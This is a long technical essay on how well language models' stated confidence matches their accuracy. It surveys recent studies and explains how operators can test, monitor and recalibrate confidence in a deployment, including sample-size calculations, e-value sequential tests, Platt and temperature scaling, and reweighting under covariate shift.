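If confidence moves with the input, but not always with accuracy, it may be following something that usually accompanies accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to identify it by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each model had to make its prediction before answering. Its accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option, and the researchers compared this with the consistency of its answers:

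consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option, and 0 if it is equally likely to pick any of them. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the researchers had kept out of the training data, but the researchers now read the confidence from a small component added to the model instead of asking the model to state it. The result therefore concerns what a model can learn about its own accuracy, which may be more than it would state.

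Over 38,581 test questions, trained confidence shifted steadily from following accuracy towards following consistency as the questions got further from the training data. In arithmetic, where the test problems were very similar to the training problems, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were quite different from the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when they were tested on science or medicine.

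Yax and colleagues compare the two signals, consistency and accuracy, to two kinds of self-knowledge. Consistency is a fact about the model's own state, so it is available for any question. Knowledge of accuracy comes from a record of past successes and failures, as an outside observer's would, and is available only for familiar kinds of questions.

Consistency is a useful guide as long as a model's consistent answers are mostly right, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model is asked which of four cities is the capital of Australia, and it puts 97% on Canberra and 1% on each of the others. On another four-option question, it puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 both times, but its accuracy is 97% on the first question and 1% on the second. Asking again won't help, because the model will almost always repeat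 its mistake. Yax and colleagues point out that training texts contain false information, so a model may produce a common falsehood as consistently as a truth. On many of the medical questions where a model reliably chose the wrong option, its trained confidence was far too high.

Consistent answers can be wrong more often in one deployment than in another. If they are right 95% of the time in one and 60% in the other, stated confidence that tracks consistency will be about equally high in both.

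A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. When Zollo and colleagues used agreement among 100 repeated answers as the measure of confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions. They acknowledge that BASC, which learns from agreement, may inherit any error a model makes consistently. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and then generated three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

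The same small study suggests that stated confidence can carry information beyond the consistency of a model's answers. Its AUROC was 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among the extra answers. But when Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, the stated confidence in the same answers changed by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the new wording would reverse the decision for 4% to 9% of answers.

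A model may also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This activity is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a method for finding a direction in that space along which some quantity increases. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one direction that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts (correlation 0.80) and another that tracked its stated confidence.

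The two directions were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A related measure of similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the model answered a question and rated its confidence in the same reply, which means they partly opposed each other. That measure reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence.

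Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Their interventions support part of this conclusion. Pushing Mistral-7B's activity along the confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics from 65% up to 99% or down to 23%, so that direction affects the number. When they used the accuracy signal to decide how far to push, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

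The right angle between the probes' directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular directions can also give related predictions if the underlying activity is correlated. The accuracy signal may partly reflect consistency, in which case it would miss the same errors. The harm from answering and rating together appeared in small models and may not extend to the reasoning models in LifeEval, whose confidence was better calibrated.

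### Does confidence training carry over?

A developer can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the training usually covers only a few kinds of question. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model states its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The training target for the first number is the share of several attempts at the same problem that succeed, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is right. Both use a squared-error reward, like the Brier score.

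The researchers then tested the second number on three question sets that the training didn't include. GPQA contains difficult science questions, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain short factual ones. The table shows the larger model's ECE before this training, after training that rewarded only correct answers, and after CALIBER.

| Questions | Correct after CALIBER | ECE before | ECE, correctness only | ECE, CALIBER |
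|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse on all four sets. If that model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99% on every set. It would have had that confidence both on mathematics, where it was right 83% of the time, and on SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time.

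CALIBER's benefit carried over almost completely to GPQA and partly to TriviaQA. The exception was SimpleQA, where, by the same arithmetic, the larger model still stated about 45% confidence on average but got only one answer in 20 right. The smaller model's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.720 to 0.296, the lowest of any method in the study. For the larger model, another method had a lower ECE than CALIBER (0.374 against 0.399) but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. As in LifeEval, confidence fell on much harder questions, but not nearly enough.

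In another experiment, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, so that the model learned the first number from the single answer and the second from the group of attempts. On mathematics, the smaller model's ECE was 0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without it. On TriviaQA, it was 0.128 with the swap and 0.082 without, and on SimpleQA, 0.529 with and 0.296 without. A developer who had tested only on familiar questions, in this case mathematics, would have had no reason to prefer the unswapped version, which was much better calibrated on the other two benchmarks.

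Training on misleading passages can also improve a model's calibration. Liu and colleagues trained their four models on about 2,000 examples that contained such passages, with rules for what to do when passages conflict or don't help. They then tested the models on four question sets, one of which had supplied the training questions, using a search method that the training had not used. Llama's average ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.193, and the worst-calibrated model's fell from 0.548 to 0.415. On the *Simpsons* question, the trained Llama detected that the three passages named three different planets and stated 10% confidence instead of 80%.

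### Commercial models in July 2026

Most of these experiments used small open models, because researchers can train them and examine their internal activity. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) instead tested 15 commercial models, all since superseded, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The models had to state a probability for each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

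Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so the last column of the table gives the score that each would have received by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model or person | Correct | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
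| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models had the same Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much from varying its confidence between questions. The volunteer gained more from this than either model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better if they had given every answer the same confidence label. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so newer models were not always well calibrated.

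Calibration also varied with the kind of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on the words of books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess among four options is right, but they answered correctly more than 25% of the time.

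## How can the stated confidence in one deployment be tested and corrected?

To find out whether answers marked "80% sure" are right 80% of the time in its own deployment, an operator has to check some of that deployment's answers. Choosing which answers to check, and checking enough of them, is harder than the arithmetic.

### A local test

A sound test follows these steps, in this order:

1. Fix the model. The tester records the version, the standing instructions, the sampling settings and the tools, and keeps them the same while collecting answers.
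2. Define a correct answer before looking at any. The rule has to settle, for example, whether a right dose with a wrong reason counts, and what to do with refusals.
3. Choose the period and the users that the result should cover.
4. Draw a random sample of real inputs from that period, with the confidence that users saw. Questions written by staff are a poor substitute, because their mix will differ from the real one.
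5. Have someone check the answers without seeing the confidence. A checker who sees "95%" may give a doubtful answer the benefit of the doubt.
6. Compare the share of correct answers at each confidence level with the confidence stated.

Answer keys need checking too. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA in which the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing "A" scored 24.8%.

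The choice of users matters because one deployment can serve people with very different questions. *β-calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) gives an example in which the average calibration error is 0.5 but the error for one user is 0.8.

Suppose the operator of deployment B follows these steps and checks 200 answers, all of them at 70%, the only confidence this model states. It finds that 108 are correct, which is 54%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the sample, is

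0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200)

or about 47% to 61%. If the true accuracy were 70%, a sample with 108 or fewer correct answers would occur about once in 700,000 tries. The claim of 70% therefore fails in B.

This calculation treats the 200 answers as independent. If each user contributed ten questions and errors on the same user's questions had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would give about as much information as 105 independent answers, and the interval would widen to about 44% to 64%. The test would still reject the claim, but it might have missed a smaller gap.

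### How many answers to check

B's error is large, so a small sample reveals it. The number of answers needed to detect a smaller error is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))]² / (c − a)²

where c is the stated confidence and a is the true accuracy. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting the error, at 80%. For a stated 70% and a true 65%, n is about 680. For a true accuracy of 54% it is only about 70, and for 68% it is about 4,200. With 200 answers, a tester would detect the five-point gap only about one time in three.

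A small test that finds no miscalibration is therefore weak evidence of calibration. If 14 of 20 answers given with 70% confidence are correct, the observed accuracy matches the stated confidence exactly, but the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 48% to 85% and includes B's true accuracy.

The figure of 680 also covers only one confidence level. If a model uses ten levels, testing each one separately would take several thousand checked answers. Testers with fewer answers can instead use all of them together to estimate the calibration intercept and slope, but these estimates will miss errors at different levels that cancel out.

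Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb for the size of such a test. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Events are counted in the rarer outcome group, which for most language models is the wrong answers. In B, 200 answers include 92 wrong ones, so the sample falls just short of the minimum. In A, where 14% of answers are wrong, the operator would have to check about 710 answers to find 100 errors and about 1,430 to find 200. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) reports that 79% of published tests of COVID-19 prediction models included fewer than the minimum of 100 events.

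Even the higher figure can be too low. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculated the sample size needed to test a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Estimating the calibration slope to within about 0.15 either way would require 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. They then simulated many studies of a perfectly calibrated model to see how far chance alone would move the calibration curve. With 949 patients, the curves spread over 5 to 15 percentage points at most risk levels. With 466 patients, enough for 200 events, they spread over 15 to 20 points. With 100 patients, the observed rate among those given a 90% risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

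The required number also rises when the predictions are close together, because a slope is hard to estimate from a narrow range. Language models' stated confidence often takes only a few high values, so the medical figures may be too low for these models.

A cautious operator can also require human review until there is good evidence that a model's error rate is acceptable. Shen used 200 checked answers to calculate an upper limit for the error rate among answers above a confidence threshold, and allowed a model to answer without human review only if that limit was acceptable. Of 22 pairings of a small model with a question set, three qualified when the acceptable error rate was 20%, and none qualified at 10%. The best pairing got about 8% of its test questions wrong, but 200 checked answers were too few to establish that its true error rate was below 10%.

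### Testing many deployments

If a company tests 40 perfectly calibrated deployments at the 5% level, it should expect two to fail by chance. The probability that at least one fails is 87%. The company could test each at the 0.125% level (5% divided by 40), which keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%. But detecting a five-point gap would then take about 1,400 answers per deployment instead of 680.

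Chance also distorts rankings. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time in all 40 deployments, and the company checks 50 answers in each. The worst deployment would typically score about 56% and the best about 84%, a gap almost as large as the real difference between A and B.

Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each deployment's result towards the average of all of them:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × average

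w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across deployments, and s is the standard error of the deployment's own result. A tester can estimate τ from how much the results vary beyond what chance would produce. If τ is 5 points and the tester has checked 50 answers, s is 6.5 points and w is 0.37. A deployment that scored 56% when the average was 70% then has an estimated accuracy of 65%. If the 56% came from 500 answers, w would be 0.86 and the estimate would be 58%. These estimates are more accurate on average than the raw scores, but a small deployment with a severe problem will look better than it is.

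The same approach works for whole calibration curves. Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, compared three ways to do this for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They had data on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals and merged the smallest hospitals to get 14 groups of 38 to 360 patients. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%. In simulations, fitting all the hospitals' curves in one joint model came closest to each hospital's true curve. They recommend the joint model particularly when hospitals have few patients.

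A company about to open a 41st deployment needs a prediction interval, like the one for the Wang model in hospitals. With an average of 70%, a τ of 5 points and 50 answers from each of the 40 existing deployments, the 95% interval is about 67% to 73% for the average and about 60% to 80% for the next deployment. Checking more answers in the existing deployments would narrow the interval for the average but hardly change the one for the next deployment, because the deployments themselves differ. Both intervals apply only if the next deployment resembles those already tested.

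Calibration measurements for groups of users within a deployment can also be noisy. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) compare groups by scaling each one's calibration error by the error that chance would produce in a group of that size, then report the worst result. When they left out the scaling, the measure became noisy.

### Watching a deployment over time

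A deployment that passes in March may fail in June, because its users or the facts may have changed. Repeating the test every day is an obvious precaution, but Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who runs a separate test at the 5% significance level on each day's answers should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

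*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing in a common method of monitoring AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. The method compares the judge's grades with human ones and repeats the test each time a new result arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

E-values allow a tester to look after every answer without this problem. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, explain them as a bet against the model's stated confidence. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Before each check, the tester names a rival probability q that the answer is correct, where the model has stated p. The stake is then multiplied by q/p if the answer is correct and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is wrong. If the model's p is right, the expected multiplier is

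p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

so the tester can't expect to gain, whatever q is. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the bet continues. A tester can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and reject the model's claim at the 5% level.

In B, the tester might choose q = 0.6. Each correct answer then multiplies the stake by 0.857, and each wrong one by 1.333. With 54% of answers correct, the stake grows by about 5% per answer and should reach 20 after roughly 60 answers. After the 200 answers in the example, it would be about 18,000. This bet gains only if the model is overconfident, so a tester who also wants to detect underconfidence could bet half the stake using q = 0.8. The tester must choose q before each outcome, but can base the choice on earlier outcomes.

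Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, had already applied e-values to weather forecasts. Henzi and colleagues wanted to replace the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, whose result depends on how the tester groups the predictions. For one set of predicted credit-card defaults in Taiwan, different reasonable groupings gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have reached almost any conclusion by choosing the grouping. Their test doesn't require that choice, but in simulations it detected miscalibration less often than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

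Some monitors detect only changes. Farran's method raises an alarm when the relationship between predictions and outcomes shifts, and is designed not to respond to constant errors. If the copy in B were overconfident by 16 points from its first day, this method would not detect the error. It can therefore supplement an initial test but can't replace one.

A warning that a model is miscalibrated is more useful if it shows what to correct. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitored models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people repay early, and every prediction may become too low even though the model still identifies the borrowers most likely to do so. Xu tests the number of early repayments each month separately from which loans were repaid. Given that number, the probability that particular loans were the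 ones repaid depends on the calibration slope but not the intercept.

Xu applied this to loans from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. For both models, the monitor for the overall level first raised an alarm in January 2018, but the test for an unacceptably low slope never did. This pattern is a reason to adjust the intercept but not to rebuild the model. A different rule, which looks for any change in the slope, detected a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018.

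A language model can likewise give more wrong answers at every confidence level, or its confidence can become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary monitoring can confuse these two problems. Xu found that even with a fixed slope, changes in the loans and in the number of repayments would have produced 70% to 78% of the month-to-month variation in the retrained model's AUROC.

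### Correcting the number

If a copy fails the test, the operator can keep its answers and recalibrate their confidence. Three standard methods use only the stated confidence c and a set of checked answers:

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of c by one fitted number, T. A T above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%.
- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a fitted number a and adds another, b.
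- Isotonic regression replaces c with the share of correct answers at similar confidence, using a step function that never falls as c rises.

In B, a temperature of 5.3 turns 70% into 54%. Platt scaling can do the same with a = 1 and b = −0.69, and isotonic regression replaces 70% with 54% directly. The corrected label is estimated from a sample, so with 200 checked answers it could still be off by several percentage points. The operator should also test the correction on answers that were not used to fit it.

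Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, is sometimes enough to correct stated confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that it cut the calibration error of language models used for content moderation by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Shen fitted all three methods to the stated confidence of small models, using 200 checked answers each time. Gemma3-1B was right on only 25.5% of science questions and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030 because b can shift the confidence past 50%. The 50% limit affected temperature scaling in eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

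Temperature scaling can make calibration worse. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that it raised one model's expected calibration error from 0.093 to 0.144, because the model's stated probabilities took only a few different values. Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.007.

Isotonic regression was about as good as Platt scaling on ECE in Shen's tests, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five. A user who wants to review the least certain tenth of the answers may find that a third of all the answers have the same confidence level. With a few hundred checked answers, Platt scaling looks like the best default.

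The correction usually has to be fitted on data from the deployment where it will be used. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations that temperature scaling could handle, one shared temperature left an average ECE of 0.157, compared with 0.072 when each had its own temperature. Thresholds also transferred badly. Shen chose thresholds that kept errors to 20% on the science questions, then applied them to TruthfulQA, where the error rates of all five models tested exceeded 20% by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

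New deployments have few checked answers of their own, so *BUDDY* (2026) combines a small local dataset with a large general one. It learns a correction from the general data and fits separate temperatures for different groups of examples. It then adjusts the result to the deployment by giving more weight to examples that resemble the local ones. With few local examples, it calibrated confidence better than the compared methods on multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

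*BUDDY* assumes that the two datasets overlap and cover the same task. The method is better suited to covariate shift than to concept shift, because resemblance would be misleading for the prescription question from Leeds and Cardiff.

### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

Recalibration by confidence alone leaves the order of the answers unchanged, as in Grimbly's tests, so it doesn't help users pick out the wrong ones. Shen proves this for any correction that always gives a higher number to a higher original confidence. Any threshold on the corrected confidence selects the same answers as some threshold on the original confidence.

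If the original confidence carried little information, the corrected numbers will be nearly constant. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for a model answering medical questions was about 48, which compressed stated confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes a Llama model whose corrected confidence ranged only from 44% to 56%.

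In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) studied models that rate texts on 14 qualities such as politeness. Platt scaling often reduced the calibration error from above 0.4 to about 0.03, but it moved the confidence scores close to the overall share of correct answers. They call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of the scores.

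Their results don't support that preference. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking as long as the coefficient a is positive. For the stated confidence of DeepSeek-R1-7B, it gave an average Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.250 for temperature scaling, which is the score a model would get by always stating 50%. A model that can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones should state confidence close to its overall accuracy.

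Recalibration by confidence also can't distinguish between inputs that started with the same confidence. B's corrected label of 54% is still 36 points too low for the easy questions. If B's users later ask equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the label will be 16 points too low overall. A correction that stays accurate when the mix of questions changes would have to use the input as well as the confidence, such as by correcting easy and hard questions separately.

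### When the checked answers mislead

Many organisations check only the answers that people complain about. Suppose users in B complain about 44 of the 92 wrong answers and 8 of the 108 correct ones. If the operator checks only those 52, it finds that 15% are correct and concludes that the model is far worse than it is. If a bank instead sends only low-confidence messages to staff, nobody learns how often the high-confidence ones are wrong.

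The operator can correct the estimate by also checking a random sample of the remaining answers and weighting them by the inverse of the sampling rate. If the operator in B checks a quarter of the 148 answers without complaints, it should find about 25 correct among 37. Each of these stands for four answers, so adding the 8 correct answers among those with complaints gives an estimate of 8 + 4 × 25 = 108, which is the true figure. This requires checking 89 answers instead of 200, but the estimate is less precise than a full check.

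Filtering answers by confidence can also distort research that uses them. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge whether sentences from Federal Reserve minutes favoured tighter monetary policy, then estimated how strongly this stance followed inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only answers above 90% confidence, which was meant to remove errors, lowered it to 0.026, further from the human estimate.

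Late outcomes cause a similar bias. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of their wound healing within 12 weeks. After four weeks, the only known outcomes are healed wounds, because no wound can yet be counted as a failure. The model therefore looks underconfident. The tester should include only patients whose 12 weeks have passed, whatever their outcome.

Delay also complicates continuous monitoring. If an economist forecasts next year's inflation every month, one unexpected shock can make many of the forecasts wrong together, and multiplying their e-values would count the same evidence several times. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two remedies, changing the stopping rule or multiplying each e-value by a correction factor. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) raises the threshold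 for outcomes that arrive k steps later from 20 to 2.718 × log(k)/0.05, which is about 125 for k = 10. A backlog of unchecked factual answers doesn't cause this problem if the errors on different questions are independent.

Users can also change the outcome by acting on the prediction, as doctors do when they treat high-risk patients. Suppose an agent states a 40% chance of completing a task, and an engineer who sees this steps in to help. If 80% of such tasks then succeed, the agent looks underconfident, although it might have succeeded only 40% of the time alone.

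A tester can avoid this by leaving a random group of cases without the intervention. *Improving model probability calibration by integration of large data sources* (2025) describes this approach in marketing, where the goal is to predict who will buy without being sent an advertisement. Only the control group, which receives no marketing, provides unbiased outcomes. That group is small, and often fewer than 1% of its members buy, so the method combines its data with the much larger but biased record of everyone else. In a hospital, withholding treatment for a test would usually be wrong, so the tester may only be able to record who was treated.

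An unannounced update can spoil a test. If B's model changes halfway through and is right 44% of the time before and 64% after, its combined accuracy is 54%, which describes neither version. When an AI judge checks the answers, the judge may change too. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of items that also have human grades. Any shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must then come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another Gemini version, this method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. An operator can monitor the tested model in a similar way by regularly asking it the same questions.

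### What a report of calibration should state

Medicine has a reporting standard for models tested in several places. Debray and colleagues developed TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist with 19 main items, after consulting 77 statisticians, epidemiologists, doctors and journal editors. Ten of its subitems are new compared with the older TRIPOD checklist for prediction models, including how researchers found and prepared data from several sources, how much the model's performance varied between places, and the results for each place. In the accompanying explanation, Debray and colleagues warn that the word "validation" is misleading because it suggests a yes-or-no verdict, when the purpose is to measure performance.

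Adapted to a language model's stated confidence, a report on this pattern would state:

- the model version, instructions, sampling settings and tools, with the date of any change;
- the period, the users, the kinds of input and the way the tester drew the sample;
- the rule for a correct answer, who applied it and whether they could see the confidence;
- how many sampled answers nobody could check, and why;
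- the number of answers and the share correct at each confidence level, with intervals;
- the results for each deployment, how much they vary beyond chance, and the prediction interval for a further one;
- any recalibration rule, the data used to fit it and its results on separate answers.

For deployment B, the main result would read: "Of 200 randomly sampled answers at 70% confidence, 108 were correct (54%, 95% interval 47% to 61%)." The report should also give the accuracy on easy and hard questions separately. Another operator who knows its own mix of easy and hard questions could then estimate how far the 70% label would be from the actual accuracy in its deployment.

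## What can be known about a deployment before its answers have been checked?

A week after a deployment opens, its operator may have thousands of users' questions and no checked answers. The developer does have checked answers from its own test, and perhaps from other deployments. These can be good evidence about the new deployment if the settings they came from resemble it in the relevant ways. The methods below differ mainly in what resemblance they assume.

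### Reweighting old answers

Under covariate shift, only the mix of questions changes, so the old checked answers are still useful. But they include too many of some kinds of question and too few of others. Reweighting corrects this by giving each checked answer a weight:

weight = input's share of the new deployment / input's share of the test

In the running example, easy questions make up half of the developer's test and nine tenths of deployment A. Their weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the weight of hard questions is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, so its estimated accuracy in A is

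0.5 × 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

Without checking any of A's answers, the developer learns that the 70% label is 16 points too low there. For deployment B the weights swap, and the estimate is 54%. The same calculation works at each confidence level a model uses. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes reweighting as a widely used strategy for this kind of shift.

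The operator needs inputs from the new deployment to work out the weights. *CORA* (2026), which presents safeguards for AI agents that operate phone apps, weights the calibration data by app. An app's weight is its share of recent unlabelled use divided by its share of the calibration data. The paper doesn't claim that the original guarantee on the agent's risk still holds exactly after this correction.

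Users' questions don't come sorted by app or difficulty, but the developer can get the weights by training a classifier to predict whether a question came from the test or from the new deployment, A. Each question's weight is the odds that it came from A. Suppose the classifier is trained on 1,000 questions from each source. If 900 of the easy questions came from A and 500 from the test, an easy question has a weight of 900/500, or 1.8. The hard questions would then include 100 from A and 500 from the test, giving each a weight of 100/500, or 0.2.

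Reweighting costs precision, because a few answers now count for a lot. The usual measure of what remains is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 checked answers, half of them easy, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 1.8² + 500 × 0.2²), or about 610. The reweighted answers therefore carry roughly as much information as 610 answers checked in the new deployment itself. This rule of thumb ignores how much the results vary. It is about right for B, but in A the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 800, because the easy questions get the most weight there and the model's results on them vary less.

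The estimate's accuracy also depends on the categories used for weighting. If all of A's easy questions were about geography, where the model in an earlier example was right only 82% of the time, accuracy in A would be 79%, but weights based only on difficulty would still give 86%. Finer categories would fix this, but each would contain fewer checked answers.

### When the test had few such inputs, or none

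Suppose hard questions make up 1% of the test and 99% of a new deployment. Then only ten of 1,000 checked test answers are to hard questions. Each of those ten gets a weight of 99, so the effective sample size is about ten. Medical researchers face the same problem when they reweight clinical trial participants to resemble patients in general. According to *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes*, the weights can become highly unstable if some kinds of patient had almost no chance of entering the trial.

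Reweighting cannot account for a kind of input that was missing from the test, because the formula for its weight divides by zero. Suppose a fifth of a new deployment's questions are in Welsh and none of the test's were. Reweighting can estimate accuracy on the other four fifths, but an operator who quotes that figure for the whole deployment is assuming, without evidence, that the model does equally well in Welsh.

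If the test had a few such inputs, the developer can make the estimate more stable but less accurate. *CORA* sets a minimum and a maximum weight. Another common method is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, an easy test answer counts three times as much as a hard one instead of nine times. The effective sample size rises from 610 to 800, but the estimate for A falls from the correct 86% to 80%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that choosing a single power ignores uncertainty about how much to correct.

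An AI judge can provide further evidence. In the approach of *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an AI model grades output from the new setting, and the developer uses human grades from elsewhere to correct for the judge's mistakes. In its basic form, the calculation is

estimate = judge's average grade in the new deployment + weighted average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the old answers

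Suppose 90% of the answers to easy questions and 50% of those to hard ones are correct, but the judge passes 94% and 60%. The judge passes 90.6% of A's answers overall, and the weighted correction of −4.6 points brings the estimate to 86%. If the developer forgot the weights, the correction would be −7 points and the estimate 83.6%, which is still much closer to 86% than the 70% from the test alone. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the weights or the judge's grades are right. Simpler ways of combining human and AI grades assume that humans graded a random sample. The paper reports that when they didn't, the resulting intervals miss the true value far too often.

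### Calibration under many weightings at once

Reweighting requires a new calculation for every deployment. A developer can instead adjust the stated confidence once so that it stays accurate under a class of weightings. This is the idea behind multicalibration, which researchers first developed to protect minority groups from systematically wrong predictions.

Let s(x) be the share of test inputs that are x, c(x) the confidence the model states on x, r(x) its chance of being right, and v(x) the weight. Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), require that

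|Σ s(x) v(x) [r(x) − c(x)]| ≤ α for every weighting v in the class

where α is a small tolerance. A weighting can be 1 for the members of a group and 0 for everyone else, so the class can include thousands of overlapping groups.

It takes one step to show why this carries over to new deployments. By the definition of the weights, input x makes up a share s(x) v(x) of the new deployment's inputs. The average gap between accuracy and confidence there is therefore

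Σ s(x) v(x) [r(x) − c(x)]

which is the quantity that the developer has already kept within α on the test. So if the new deployment's weighting belongs to the class, the model's average confidence there is within α of its accuracy, even though the developer had no data from it. The derivation assumes that r(x) is the same in both places, which is covariate shift again.

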